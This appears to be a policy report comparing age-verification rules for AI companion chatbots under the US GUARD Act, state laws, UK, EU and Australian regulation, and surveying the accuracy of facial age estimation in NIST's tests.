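The data rules apply to both operators and vendors, whereas the original bill covered only operators. Operators and vendors must limit collection to what is "minimally necessary", protect the data against unauthorised access and encrypt it in transit. The bill does not expressly require them to encrypt it in storage, which is usually where ID photographs are when they are breached. The U.S. attorney general can seek penalties for violations of these rules and state attorneys general can seek court orders, but the bill does not give users the right to sue if their licence is leaked.

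Companies may keep the data no longer than is "reasonably necessary" to verify that the user is an adult "or maintain compliance with this Act". Verifying a licence takes minutes, but maintaining compliance has no obvious end, so a cautious lawyer could advise keeping evidence of each check for as long as a regulator might ask for it. New York's requirement to delete the data immediately is much stricter, and even a limit of a fixed number of days would be easier to enforce.

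The ban on transfers may be stricter than its drafters intended. Operators and vendors may not share age-check data with "any other entity" or sell it to one. This would stop a vendor from selling face scans, and it would probably stop an operator from passing ID photographs to a support contractor, as Discord did. But vendors such as Persona process face data on other companies' cloud services. A literal reading could forbid that too, and could even raise doubts about whether a vendor may tell the operator a user's birth date. A court would probably allow any sharing needed for the permitted use of vendors, but an explicit exception would remove the uncertainty.

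### Does repeated verification conflict with minimal collection?

The GUARD Act also requires operators to "periodically re-verify" accounts they have already verified, but it sets no interval. The Record reported that users would have to produce ID, biometric or financial data every time they talked to an AI companion, which the text does not require.

A verified adult remains an adult, so a second check is useful only because someone else, such as a younger brother who knows the password, may now be using the account. But the bill requires the operator to repeat the full age verification process rather than just confirm that the user is the same person.

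An operator that relies on documents can meet this requirement in two main ways. It can delete each licence after the check and require another upload next time, or it can store the image or a template of the face between checks and compare the user with it.

Suppose a service has one million adult users and checks each of them once a year. In the five years after the initial checks, it collects five million more uploads. If it spreads the checks evenly over the year and deletes each upload after seven days, the period OpenAI gives for Persona, it holds about 19,000 at any moment. If it instead keeps each user's data until the next check, it holds all one million, and a thief who broke in would find about fifty times as much.

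Repeated verification makes it harder to keep data collection minimal, but prompt deletion limits the damage considerably. The freeze is more worrying because, if most users unlocked their accounts in the same week, even a service that deleted everything after seven days would briefly hold nearly a million documents or scans.

The bill allows the user's phone or app store to confirm their age again without a new upload. This would reduce the conflict further, but someone must have collected the identification once. Congress could also tie re-verification to signs that an account has changed hands, much as Colorado's draft rules require a new assessment when new signals appear.

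### Where the federal bills stand

The GUARD Act is waiting for a vote by the full Senate. The tracking site Bill Sponsor lists its latest action as placement on the Senate calendar on 11 May 2026. The House has passed the KIDS Act, but the Senate must also pass it before it can become law. The CHATBOT Act began in the Senate and would also need the House's approval. In late October, LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

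All three bills will expire if they do not pass both chambers before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors can introduce them again. If the GUARD Act became law, it would not replace stricter state laws, because it preserves any that protect users at least as well. A company could then have to ban minors from companions nationally and also meet New York's rules on deletion.

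### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* decided

Opponents of these laws may do better in court than they have in the legislatures. Under the First Amendment, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means of doing so.

In June 2025, the Supreme Court applied a less strict test to age verification for pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law requires a commercial website to verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors.

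Justice Clarence Thomas started from the old rule that a state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even when adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. He concluded that adults have no right to reach the material without proving their age, and that the burden on them is only incidental, so intermediate scrutiny applies. Under that standard, a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but the state does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

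Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in protecting children, but argued that the law directly burdened adults' access to lawful speech because of the speech's content. She would therefore have required Texas to show that no law less burdensome to adults would protect children about as well. She also thought that showing ID to a pornography site deters people more than showing it to a shop assistant, because the user must worry about what happens to the record.

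### Does the reasoning reach chatbots?

It fits Georgia's bill best, because that bill requires proof of age only for features that may produce sexually explicit content, which is close to what Texas did. The same reasoning should help defend the parts of the other laws that concern sexual role-play with minors, as long as the material is obscene for minors and not merely about sex.

The reasoning of *Paxton* fits friendship and flattery much less well. Minors have free-speech rights too, and in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to them. The Court refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children just because they thought it harmful. A chatbot that gives a 16-year-old an opinion of a novel is not producing obscenity. A state that makes adults show ID before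 they can hear such opinions cannot simply rely on *Paxton*.

Breadth also matters, because a law that locks a whole service until users prove they are adults burdens far more speech than one that locks a single feature. Texas required age checks on sites with a large share of sexual material, whereas people use a general assistant mostly for things that are lawful for everybody, such as homework, recipes and computer code. The GUARD Act is vulnerable on this point if courts read "AI companion" broadly. California can answer that its law doesn't require operators to check ages, but an opponent would reply that the alternative to checking limits adults to two hours a day.

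Defenders of the laws can also argue, without relying on *Paxton*, that the laws regulate how a product behaves. A rule against making a child feel guilty for ending a conversation resembles a safety standard more than a ban on an idea, and the government has long been able to restrict deceptive commercial claims. The argument works well for rules against a chatbot claiming to be human or a licensed therapist. It is weaker for New York's rule on personal opinions, because the state can identify a violation only by examining what the chatbot wrote.

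### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the case for First Amendment protection rests on the rights of its developers and users. Developers decide how a chatbot should answer, train it accordingly and add safeguards. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the answer might differ if an AI system chose the posts and no human had decided what it should favour. This doubt is more serious for chatbots because their developers usually don't know what they will write next.

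The users' side of the argument is stronger. People have a right to receive information as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad, regardless of whether the foreign sender had free speech rights. Chatbot users also speak when they write prompts. An age check before a conversation therefore burdens users' ability to speak and to receive information, even if nobody counts as the author of the chatbot's reply.

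In the best-known case on whether chatbot output is speech, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and it does not bind other judges.

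Legislators clearly expect lawsuits. In remarks published by his office, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a co-sponsor of the GUARD Act, warned colleagues that they would hear a lot about the First Amendment from industry lobbyists. The bill declares that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest". Strict scrutiny requires such an interest, but courts do not have to accept Congress's word that one exists. The committee also added a clause that would keep the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it. SB 1119 and New York's law have similar clauses.

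SB 1119 borrows a standard from the age-assurance duty in California's social media law. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged that duty as part of a lawsuit against the law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court held that this part of the challenge came too early, because the duty would not start until 2027 and the state had not finished its regulations. That objection will weaken when the duty starts on 1 January 2027, the same day that New York's law and SB 1119's own requirement to check ages or protect everyone take effect.

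## What do the UK, the EU and Australia require?

The UK and the EU still rely mostly on laws meant for social media, search engines and pornography, which apply to a chatbot only if it works like one of those services. Australia is closer to the US states that have written laws specifically for chatbots, because it has enforceable codes that deal with AI companions directly. A companion app may therefore have to check ages in Australia but not be covered by the main online safety laws in the UK or the EU.

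### Which chatbots does the UK's Online Safety Act cover?

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls under the UK's Online Safety Act if its users can share content with one another, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it publishes pornographic images, video or audio. Other chatbots are outside the Act. Pornographic text is not on this list, so a companion app that only exchanges text with its user could escape the rules even if the messages are sexual. Sexual messages were central to Megan Garcia's complaint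 against Character.AI.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers assistants that search the web and platforms on which users share the characters they create. The law firm CMS says it may not cover Replika, a companion app in which each user talks only to an AI. The government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. However, coverage depends on how a product works, so the Act can cover one chatbot but not another that is equally dangerous. This limit affected Ofcom in 2026, when it investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

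A chatbot that the Act covers does not always have to check ages. A publisher of pornography must check them. A service on which users share content must also do so if it allows pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but it generally need not if its terms ban that material for everyone. Search services must minimise the risk of children finding such material, but the Act does not expressly require them to check ages. A general assistant with web search may therefore be able to comply by making its answers safer for everybody.

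### What does the UK government plan to change?

Parliament passed two laws in April 2026 that give ministers more powers to regulate online services, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains. The Crime and Policing Act lets them extend the duties on illegal content to chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act lets them restrict children's access to online services and features.

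The government began consulting on the first power on 8 December 2026. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and regulations will follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals concern material that is illegal whoever sees it, such as child sexual abuse images and encouragement of suicide, so operators could comply without knowing anyone's age.

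The plans under the second law do depend on age. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out two rules in its June 2026 progress statement, *Growing up in the online world*. Chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships will have to exclude everyone under 18. General chatbots will stay open to children, but users will have to prove they are over 18 before using features that enable sexually explicit interaction. This resembles Georgia's bill and would spare most adults a check, since only those who want the explicit features would need one.

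According to CMS, critics say the plan misses general companion apps, which can foster emotional dependency without being mainly sexual. The government partly addressed this in July. In a fuller response with the same title, DSIT announced that chatbots would have to impose regular breaks on users under 18. It also said it might ban children from some chatbots that give harmful mental-health advice, if other safeguards fail. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt from the new measures.

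The rule on breaks may lead to more age checks than the government suggests. An operator needs some idea of which users are younger to interrupt only them. It could rely on the birth dates users declare, infer ages from their behaviour or interrupt everyone. DSIT has not yet decided how long or frequent the breaks should be, and the regulations will have to specify how certain an operator must be about a user's age.

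These chatbot measures will not bind operators until ministers make the regulations. DSIT planned to put the first set before Parliament by the end of 2026, but that set concerns a ban on social media for under-16s, due to start in spring 2027. Further regulations should follow within a year of the July response. According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, the Act requires ministers to lay the first set within 12 months of the progress statement, or explain the delay and lay it within another six months.

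The social media ban may also cover a few chatbots. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) quotes a minister who said the ban would cover platforms that have an algorithm, let users post material and exist so that users can interact online. A platform where users publish chatbot characters and an algorithm recommends them might fit this description, but an app in which people talk only to an AI would not.

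### What does Ofcom accept as proof of age?

The Online Safety Act requires age checks to be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's January 2025 guidance sets four criteria for meeting this standard. A method must be accurate in tests and robust under real conditions, including when children try simple tricks to get round it. It must also give reliable results and treat different groups of people fairly. Ofcom did not set a minimum accuracy rate, so a company has to judge whether its method is good enough and be ready to defend that choice.

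The guidance lists seven methods that can qualify:

- matching a photo ID to the user's face
- face estimation
- a credit card check
- confirmation from a bank
- confirmation from a mobile network
- a digital identity service
- an estimate based on where else the user's email address has appeared

Self-declaration does not qualify, and neither does paying by debit card, since children can have one. Operators can use several methods on Ofcom's list without collecting a passport or driving licence, but Ofcom doesn't require them to choose the least intrusive. A provider of pornography must also keep a written record of its method and of how it considered privacy law when choosing it.

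Checking whether someone is over 16 is a different task, because many 16-year-olds have no credit card or driving licence. The government therefore asked Ofcom to study it, and Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. According to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026), Ofcom backed four kinds of check, and many adults will have to take one too.

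The UK government has emphasised that some adults won't need a new age check. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) explains that a platform could accept an account that has been open for more than 16 years, is linked to a credit card, or uses an email address that has already been age-verified. An account's age is good evidence that its holder is over 16, unless the account has changed hands, and the platform already has this information. But it is little help for a new chatbot account, and it can't show that someone is over 18 until the account has been open that long.

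DSIT also wants to develop reusable checks, which would confirm that someone meets an age limit without asking for full ID each time. It reported that 63% of respondents to its full consultation, and 81% to the parents' version, agreed that adults should complete age checks more often if this makes children safer. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure national opinion, and the question assumed that the checks work. DSIT decided not to require age checks for VPNs, which can hide the country a user is in, partly because respondents warned that such checks would create new privacy and security risks.

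### What must UK companies do with the data?

Ofcom decides whether an age check is good enough, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that checks ages must have a legal ground for doing so and collect no more data than it needs. It may keep the data only as long as the purpose requires, and because the law sets no fixed period, the company must justify the one it chooses. If a check is likely to put people at high risk, the company must assess those risks in advance.

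CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) reports that the two regulators issued joint advice in March 2026. They told organisations to collect only the data needed to show an age or age range, to limit how long they keep it and not to reuse it for other purposes. CaraComp is a face-recognition company, and its article relies on another vendor's summary.

The ICO's Children's Code offers a choice much like the one in California's SB 1119. An online service that children are likely to use can either establish its users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risks or apply the code's protections to everyone. These protections, such as high privacy settings by default, cover how a service uses personal data, not what a chatbot may say. An operator can therefore comply with the code without checking ages and still need an age check under the Online Safety Act.

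The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a serious breach of data protection law. In October 2023, it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot the company had added to Snapchat. The ICO was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

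### Whom has Ofcom fined?

Ofcom's fines over missing age checks have mostly gone to pornography companies. In February 2026, it fined Kick Online Entertainment £800,000 for not having age checks. Eleven days later, it fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million, plus £50,000 for not answering a request for information. In May, it fined Youngtek Solutions £500,000 because its four sites had gone about two months without adequate checks, plus £100,000 for not answering a formal request.

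Youngtek responded by introducing age checks, while the provider of fapello.com, which Ofcom fined £630,000 in July, blocked visitors from the UK. Another provider introduced age checks, and in September Ofcom fined it £700,000 for previously having none and £30,000 for not responding to a request for information. By December 2025, Ofcom had found that more than half of the 100 most popular adult services in the UK used age assurance. In September 2026, it opened an investigation into Aylo, the much larger company that runs Pornhub.

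Ofcom's latest fines, reported on 2 December 2026, total £875,000. CaraComp lists the four providers as Web Prime (£400,000, the largest fine), Porntrex, Cyberitic and ZD Media. Its headline connects the fines with identity leaks, but the article says Ofcom imposed them because the companies had not made sure that visitors were adults.

Ofcom has difficulty collecting its fines. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), reported on 6 October that Ofcom had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies are based abroad, and some have structured themselves to avoid enforcement. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it in the UK, but not merely because its provider has failed to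 pay a fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could change this.

The low payment rate partly reflects Ofcom's decision to start with small, risky sites. Griffiths thinks larger companies are more likely to pay because more of them have assets in the UK. This should apply to the biggest chatbot operators too, though perhaps not to a small companion app run from abroad.

None of these named companies was fined for operating a chatbot. Griffiths' letter does not name the 11 providers in its totals, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of them ran a chatbot. Smith writes that, three years after the Act became law, its supporters think Ofcom is too cautious and slow, while its critics complain about privacy, excessive age checks and the burden on small forums. Ofcom replies that it has to consult, gather evidence and give companies a chance to respond.

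### What does EU law require of online platforms?

Under Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms that minors can use must protect young users' privacy and keep them safe to a high standard, by means that are "appropriate and proportionate". The article also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from Article 28.

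Article 28 of the DSA leaves out many chatbots, for much the same reason as the UK's Act. It applies to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public at their request. A private conversation with an AI is not spread to the public. Article 28 can therefore apply to a social network with a built-in chatbot, or to a site where users publish characters for others, but probably not to a companion app with no public features.

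The DSA can also apply to chatbots that work as search engines. If one has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the European Commission can designate it as a very large online search engine, and its operator must then assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to children. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. These duties could lead a company to check users' ages, but it can choose other ways to reduce the risks.

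Under the third paragraph of Article 28, platforms do not have to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. EU legislators did not want a law protecting children's privacy to become a reason to collect more data about everyone. The paragraph doesn't forbid age checks, though. A platform that declines to check must still show that its other measures, such as safe settings for all users, protect children well enough.

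The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities supervise most of the others. In May 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, partly because it suspected that the sites relied only on visitors stating that they were adults.

Two rules in the EU's AI Act do apply to private chatbots, though neither requires an age check. One bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The other has required operators since August 2026 to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI.

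### What do the Commission's guidelines add?

The Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has complied, so a large company that ignores them takes a risk. It can still use other measures if it can show that they protect children equally well.

The guidelines recommend age verification for high-risk services, such as pornography and gambling, and for platforms whose terms admit only adults because of risks to minors. They also recommend it where national law sets a minimum age. Age estimation can be enough when the risk is moderate, or when a platform's rules set a limit below 18. Self-declaration does not meet the standard in any of these cases.

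Before using any age check, a platform should consider whether a less intrusive measure would protect children equally well, according to the Commission's guidelines. If it does check ages, it should offer more than one method and a way to challenge a wrong result. The Commission favours designs in which the platform learns only whether the user meets the age limit, and the company that confirms the age does not learn which service the user is visiting. The Commission has also introduced an app that gives platforms a cryptographic proof of age. However, users must first set it up with a government ID or similar credential (Kolas, 2026, *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*).

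Under the guidelines, chatbots that form part of a platform should not switch on automatically for minors, and the platform should not push minors to use them. This is relevant to the chatbots that social networks have added to their apps, but the guidelines do not cover a separate companion app that falls outside Article 28.

### How does the GDPR limit the use of documents and faces?

The GDPR applies to every chatbot operator that handles the data of people in the EU, including operators the DSA doesn't cover. It requires companies to collect only the data they need, use it for a stated purpose and delete it when that purpose ends. Collecting an image of a whole passport is hard to reconcile with these rules if the operator only needs to know whether the user is old enough. A vendor could reduce the problem by letting users cover everything except their birth date and photograph, then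 keeping only the result of the check.

The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify a particular person. Comparing a selfie with the photo on a licence normally falls under this rule, because its purpose is to confirm that both show the same person. Estimating an age from a selfie may not, as long as nobody uses the scan for identification. The company is still processing personal data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply.

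Under EU law, a company needs one of a short list of justifications to use specially protected data. The most likely one for an age check is the user's explicit consent, which must be freely given. Whether it is freely given is doubtful if a user who refuses a face scan loses access to the service. Offering another method, such as confirmation from a bank, makes the consent more convincing. The UK has kept essentially the same rules.

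In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out ten principles for age checks, including that the checks should not give companies extra ways to identify, locate, profile or track people. Like the Commission's guidelines, the board's statement is guidance, but it interprets the GDPR, under which authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

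In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under this law, partly over its age checks. Luka said that it excluded minors, but the authority found that it had no way of checking users' ages when the investigation began in 2023, and that the checks it later added were still inadequate. The authority also objected to Luka's legal grounds for using people's data and to its privacy policy. The case shows that data protection law can require a company to find out more about its users as well as limit what it collects.

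When an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, the GDPR lets children consent for themselves from age 16, although countries may lower this to 13. For younger children, the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that a parent has agreed. The UK chose 13, but Mondaq reports that ministers can now set any age from 13 to 16 and make rules on how companies verify age.

### Is there an EU minimum age for AI companions?

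In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a resolution, by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions, calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent.

The resolution has no legal force. An EU-wide limit would need a legislative proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the national governments. If they adopted it, companion apps that Article 28 does not currently cover would have to distinguish children from adults and verify that the person giving consent was the child's parent. Verifying this would require data about the parent and possibly about their relationship to the child.

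### What do Australia's codes require of AI companions?

Australia regulates companion chatbots through codes that industry groups draft under the Online Safety Act 2021. The online safety regulator, eSafety, registers codes that offer enough protection, which makes them enforceable. The codes that cover AI companions took effect on 9 March 2026.

Australia's codes cover material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography, severe violence and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. An operator must assess how likely its chatbot is to produce such material. If the risk is high enough, the operator must use appropriate age assurance or other safeguards to keep the material from children. Because the codes are based on what a chatbot can produce, they apply even to private companion apps whose users never interact with one another.

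The codes accept many methods, including photo ID, face estimation, credit card checks, digital identity systems and age inference by AI. A parent can also vouch for a child's age, and an operator can rely on an outside company that has already checked the user. Self-declaration alone is not enough. As in the UK, an operator can comply without seeing a document, but it may decide that asking for one is the easiest way to show that its check works.

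eSafety started asking questions before the codes took effect. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four companion companies, including Character Technologies, and asked how they protected children from sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. A company that ignored such a notice could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. If an operator breaks a code, eSafety can order it to comply, and a company that disobeys the order risks a penalty of up to 150,000 penalty units. Australia adjusts the value of these units over time, and the maximum stood at A$49.5 million when the under-16 law took effect in December 2025.

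### How does Australia's under-16 law protect identity data?

Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. The platforms include Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X, according to the DCMS fact sheet. The law covers services for which social interaction between users is a significant purpose. An app in which people talk only to an AI falls outside it because a chatbot is not a user. The UK plans to use the same model. Breaking the Australian law carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying an order under the codes.

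Australia's law matters for chatbots mainly as an example of how to limit the data that age checks collect. A platform may request government ID or use the country's accredited digital identity system only if it also offers a reasonable alternative, so that people who have no ID or do not want to upload it can still show that they are old enough. Users might still choose ID because it is quicker or because a face estimate has already failed.

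The law also requires a company to destroy the personal information it collects to check someone's age, once it has used the information for the purposes it was collected for. The company may use the information for something else only with the person's specific and voluntary consent, which must be easy to withdraw, or in limited cases that privacy law allows. Breaking these rules counts as an interference with privacy, for which the most serious penalties can exceed A$50 million.

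The duty to destroy data is stronger than the GDPR's general rule on retention, but it sets no deadline in hours or days. Because it refers to "purposes" in the plural, a platform that collects a licence both to check age and to prevent fraud could argue that it needs to keep the licence until the second purpose ends. New York's rule is clearer because it requires immediate deletion.

These protections cover information that companies collect to enforce the social media limit, not checks that a companion app carries out under the codes. The app must follow Australia's general Privacy Act, which requires companies to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need but exempts many businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. Somebody who uploads a licence to a companion chatbot may therefore have weaker protection than somebody who uploads the same licence to Instagram,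 although the chatbot may hold far more information about their private life.

### How do the three systems compare?

The table shows the rules in force in December 2026 and marks plans and guidance separately.

| | UK | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that let users share content, search several sites or publish pornography; plans to cover more | DSA: mainly chatbots on public platforms or in very large search engines; GDPR: any that handle personal data | Codes: chatbots that may produce material unsuitable for children; the under-16 law does not cover private chatbots |
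| Age threshold | 18 for pornography and some other harmful content; planned limit of 18 for sexual chatbots and explicit features | No EU-wide minimum for chatbots; Parliament's call for 16 is not binding | 18 for restricted material; 16 for social media accounts |
| Accepted methods | Any "highly effective" method, such as ID matching, face estimation, or a bank or credit card check | No method required by Article 28; guidelines recommend verification for high risks and estimation for moderate ones | Photo ID, face estimation, credit card, digital identity, inference, a parent's word or an outside company's check; social media cannot offer government ID alone |
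| Data rules | Minimum collection, limited retention and extra protection for biometric identification; no fixed deletion deadline | The same principles under the GDPR | Privacy Act for chatbots; social media platforms must destroy age-check data after use |
| Maximum penalties | Online Safety Act: £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue; data protection: £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | DSA: 6% of turnover; GDPR: €20 million or 4% of turnover | 150,000 penalty units for disobeying an order under the codes or breaking the under-16 law; separate privacy penalties |

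## How is age estimated, and how often is the estimate wrong?

Software can estimate people's ages from their faces or infer them from how they use an account. On good photographs, the best facial algorithms misjudge the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by about two years on average. That is accurate enough to tell most 14-year-olds from 25-year-olds, but not to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. There is much less evidence about how accurately age can be inferred from account use.

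### From a selfie to a decision

Facial estimation starts with a selfie or short video from the user's phone or webcam. Software finds the face, then checks that a live person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. This check is called liveness detection.

The image then goes to a neural network, a program trained on many photographs of people whose ages are known. During training, the network estimates the age in each photograph, and the training software adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can estimate the age of someone whose photograph it has never processed. It doesn't need to identify the person. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the method doesn't require a company to keep the image, although a company may still do so.

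The network produces a number, such as 23.4, and sometimes a margin of error. The operator or its vendor compares the number with a threshold. Because the estimates are imprecise, the threshold is usually a challenge age, set above the legal age. For a legal age of 18, Rijo gives 25 as the standard choice. Anyone with an estimate of 25 or more passes, and everyone else must prove their age another way, such as with a document, a credit card or a check with their mobile network.

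### What the average error leaves out

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. For *n* people, it is:

mean absolute error = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) ÷ *n*

Suppose the software estimates a 16-year-old's age as 19, a 20-year-old's as 19 and a 30-year-old's as 32. The errors are three years, one year and two years, so the mean absolute error is two years. With a pass mark of 18, only the first error affects the result, because it lets a minor through, whereas both adults would pass with or without the error.

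Mean absolute error can therefore be misleading. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) calls it inappropriate for judging age checks because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. In the paper's results for people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from the company Daon had a larger mean absolute error than one from Neurotechnology, at 4.1 years against 3.7. But with a challenge age of 25, Daon's algorithm passed 14% of 17-year-olds, while Neurotechnology's passed 35%.

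### How NIST tests the algorithms

Hanaoka and colleagues work at NIST, the US government's measurement agency, which runs the main public test of facial age estimation. Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm for free and can submit again after four months. NIST runs each algorithm on about 11 million photographs stored on its own servers.

The photographs come from four sources. Police took the first set after arrests in the United States, and consular staff in Mexico took the second for visa applications. The third set contains immigration office portraits of people from around the world. The fourth contains webcam photographs of travellers entering the United States, which often have poor contrast or show the head turned.

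An algorithm's error can depend heavily on the source of the photographs. In the August 2025 results, which cover 33 algorithms, one algorithm had a mean absolute error of 2.8 years on the police photographs of 18-to-24-year-olds and 10.5 years on the visa photographs. An algorithm from Innovatrics had the lowest error on any set, 1.9 years on the police photographs. Its error was 2.4 years on the webcam images, which are probably the closest to a selfie.

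Age estimation from photographs has improved since NIST first tested it in 2014. On the same visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in that test to 3.1 years in the first round of the current one, which NIST published in 2024.

The table shows how five of the 33 algorithms performed on the immigration-office portraits. The last four columns give false acceptance rates with a challenge age of 25, meaning the share of minors the algorithm estimated to be 25 or older.

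| Algorithm | Mean absolute error, ages 18–24 | Age 14 | Age 17 | Boys 14–17 | Girls 14–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, second entry | 2.6 years | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Regula | 2.2 years | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Cognitec | 2.5 years | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Yoti, third entry | 3.3 years | 1.0% | 6.7% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Neurotechnology, first entry | 3.7 years | 20.0% | 35.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% |

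The figures for single ages give equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth, while the figures for boys and girls depend on the mix of people in the photographs. This is why Yoti's rate for 17-year-olds can be higher than its rates for both boys and girls.

NIST has updated the results several times since. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the lowest false acceptance rate with a challenge age of 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, plus or minus one percentage point. This appears to be the rate for 17-year-olds, because the publication's older figure for Yoti matches NIST's rate for that age. If so, the best result has hardly changed since August 2025. But the weaker vendors are catching up. Dermalog achieved the 1.7% rate, and its previous entry passed 15% of 17-year-olds.

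An operator can't simply buy the top-ranked algorithm. NIST published its latest results on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the threshold, the image resolution, the demographic groups and the weight given to each age.

### Error by age, sex and region of birth

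False acceptance rises steeply as minors get closer to adulthood. Regula's algorithm passed about one in 1,000 of the 14-year-olds and one in 40 of the 17-year-olds. A test with many 14-year-olds can therefore greatly understate how often an algorithm would wrongly pass minors on a service that mostly attracts older teenagers.

Girls passed as adults more often than boys did with 30 of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 results, sometimes by a wide margin. The vendor Yoti reported a 99% success rate for ages 13 to 17 in laboratory conditions, according to Lueks and colleagues. In NIST's test, with a challenge age of 25, Yoti's latest entry at the time stopped 99% of boys aged 14 to 17 but 94% of girls. NIST does not know why errors are higher for female faces.

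NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Among 17-year-old boys, Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 6% of those born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Gaps remain in the best algorithms, but they are smaller. Regula's algorithm passed none of the East European boys and 3% of the West African boys. Among 17-year-old girls, it passed 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 7% of those born in East Africa. The groups are small, so these percentages are uncertain by a few points.

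The pattern also differs between algorithms. Dermalog's two older entries passed 31% of East European girls aged 17, but only 11% to 13% of East African girls. An operator that wants to treat groups fairly, as Ofcom's guidance requires, needs results for the algorithm it uses and for users like its own.

If the software overestimates a minor's age, the minor can pass as an adult and lose protection. The same error makes an adult less likely to need a document. Adults whose ages the software tends to underestimate will have to upload documents more often.

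### What NIST's test leaves out

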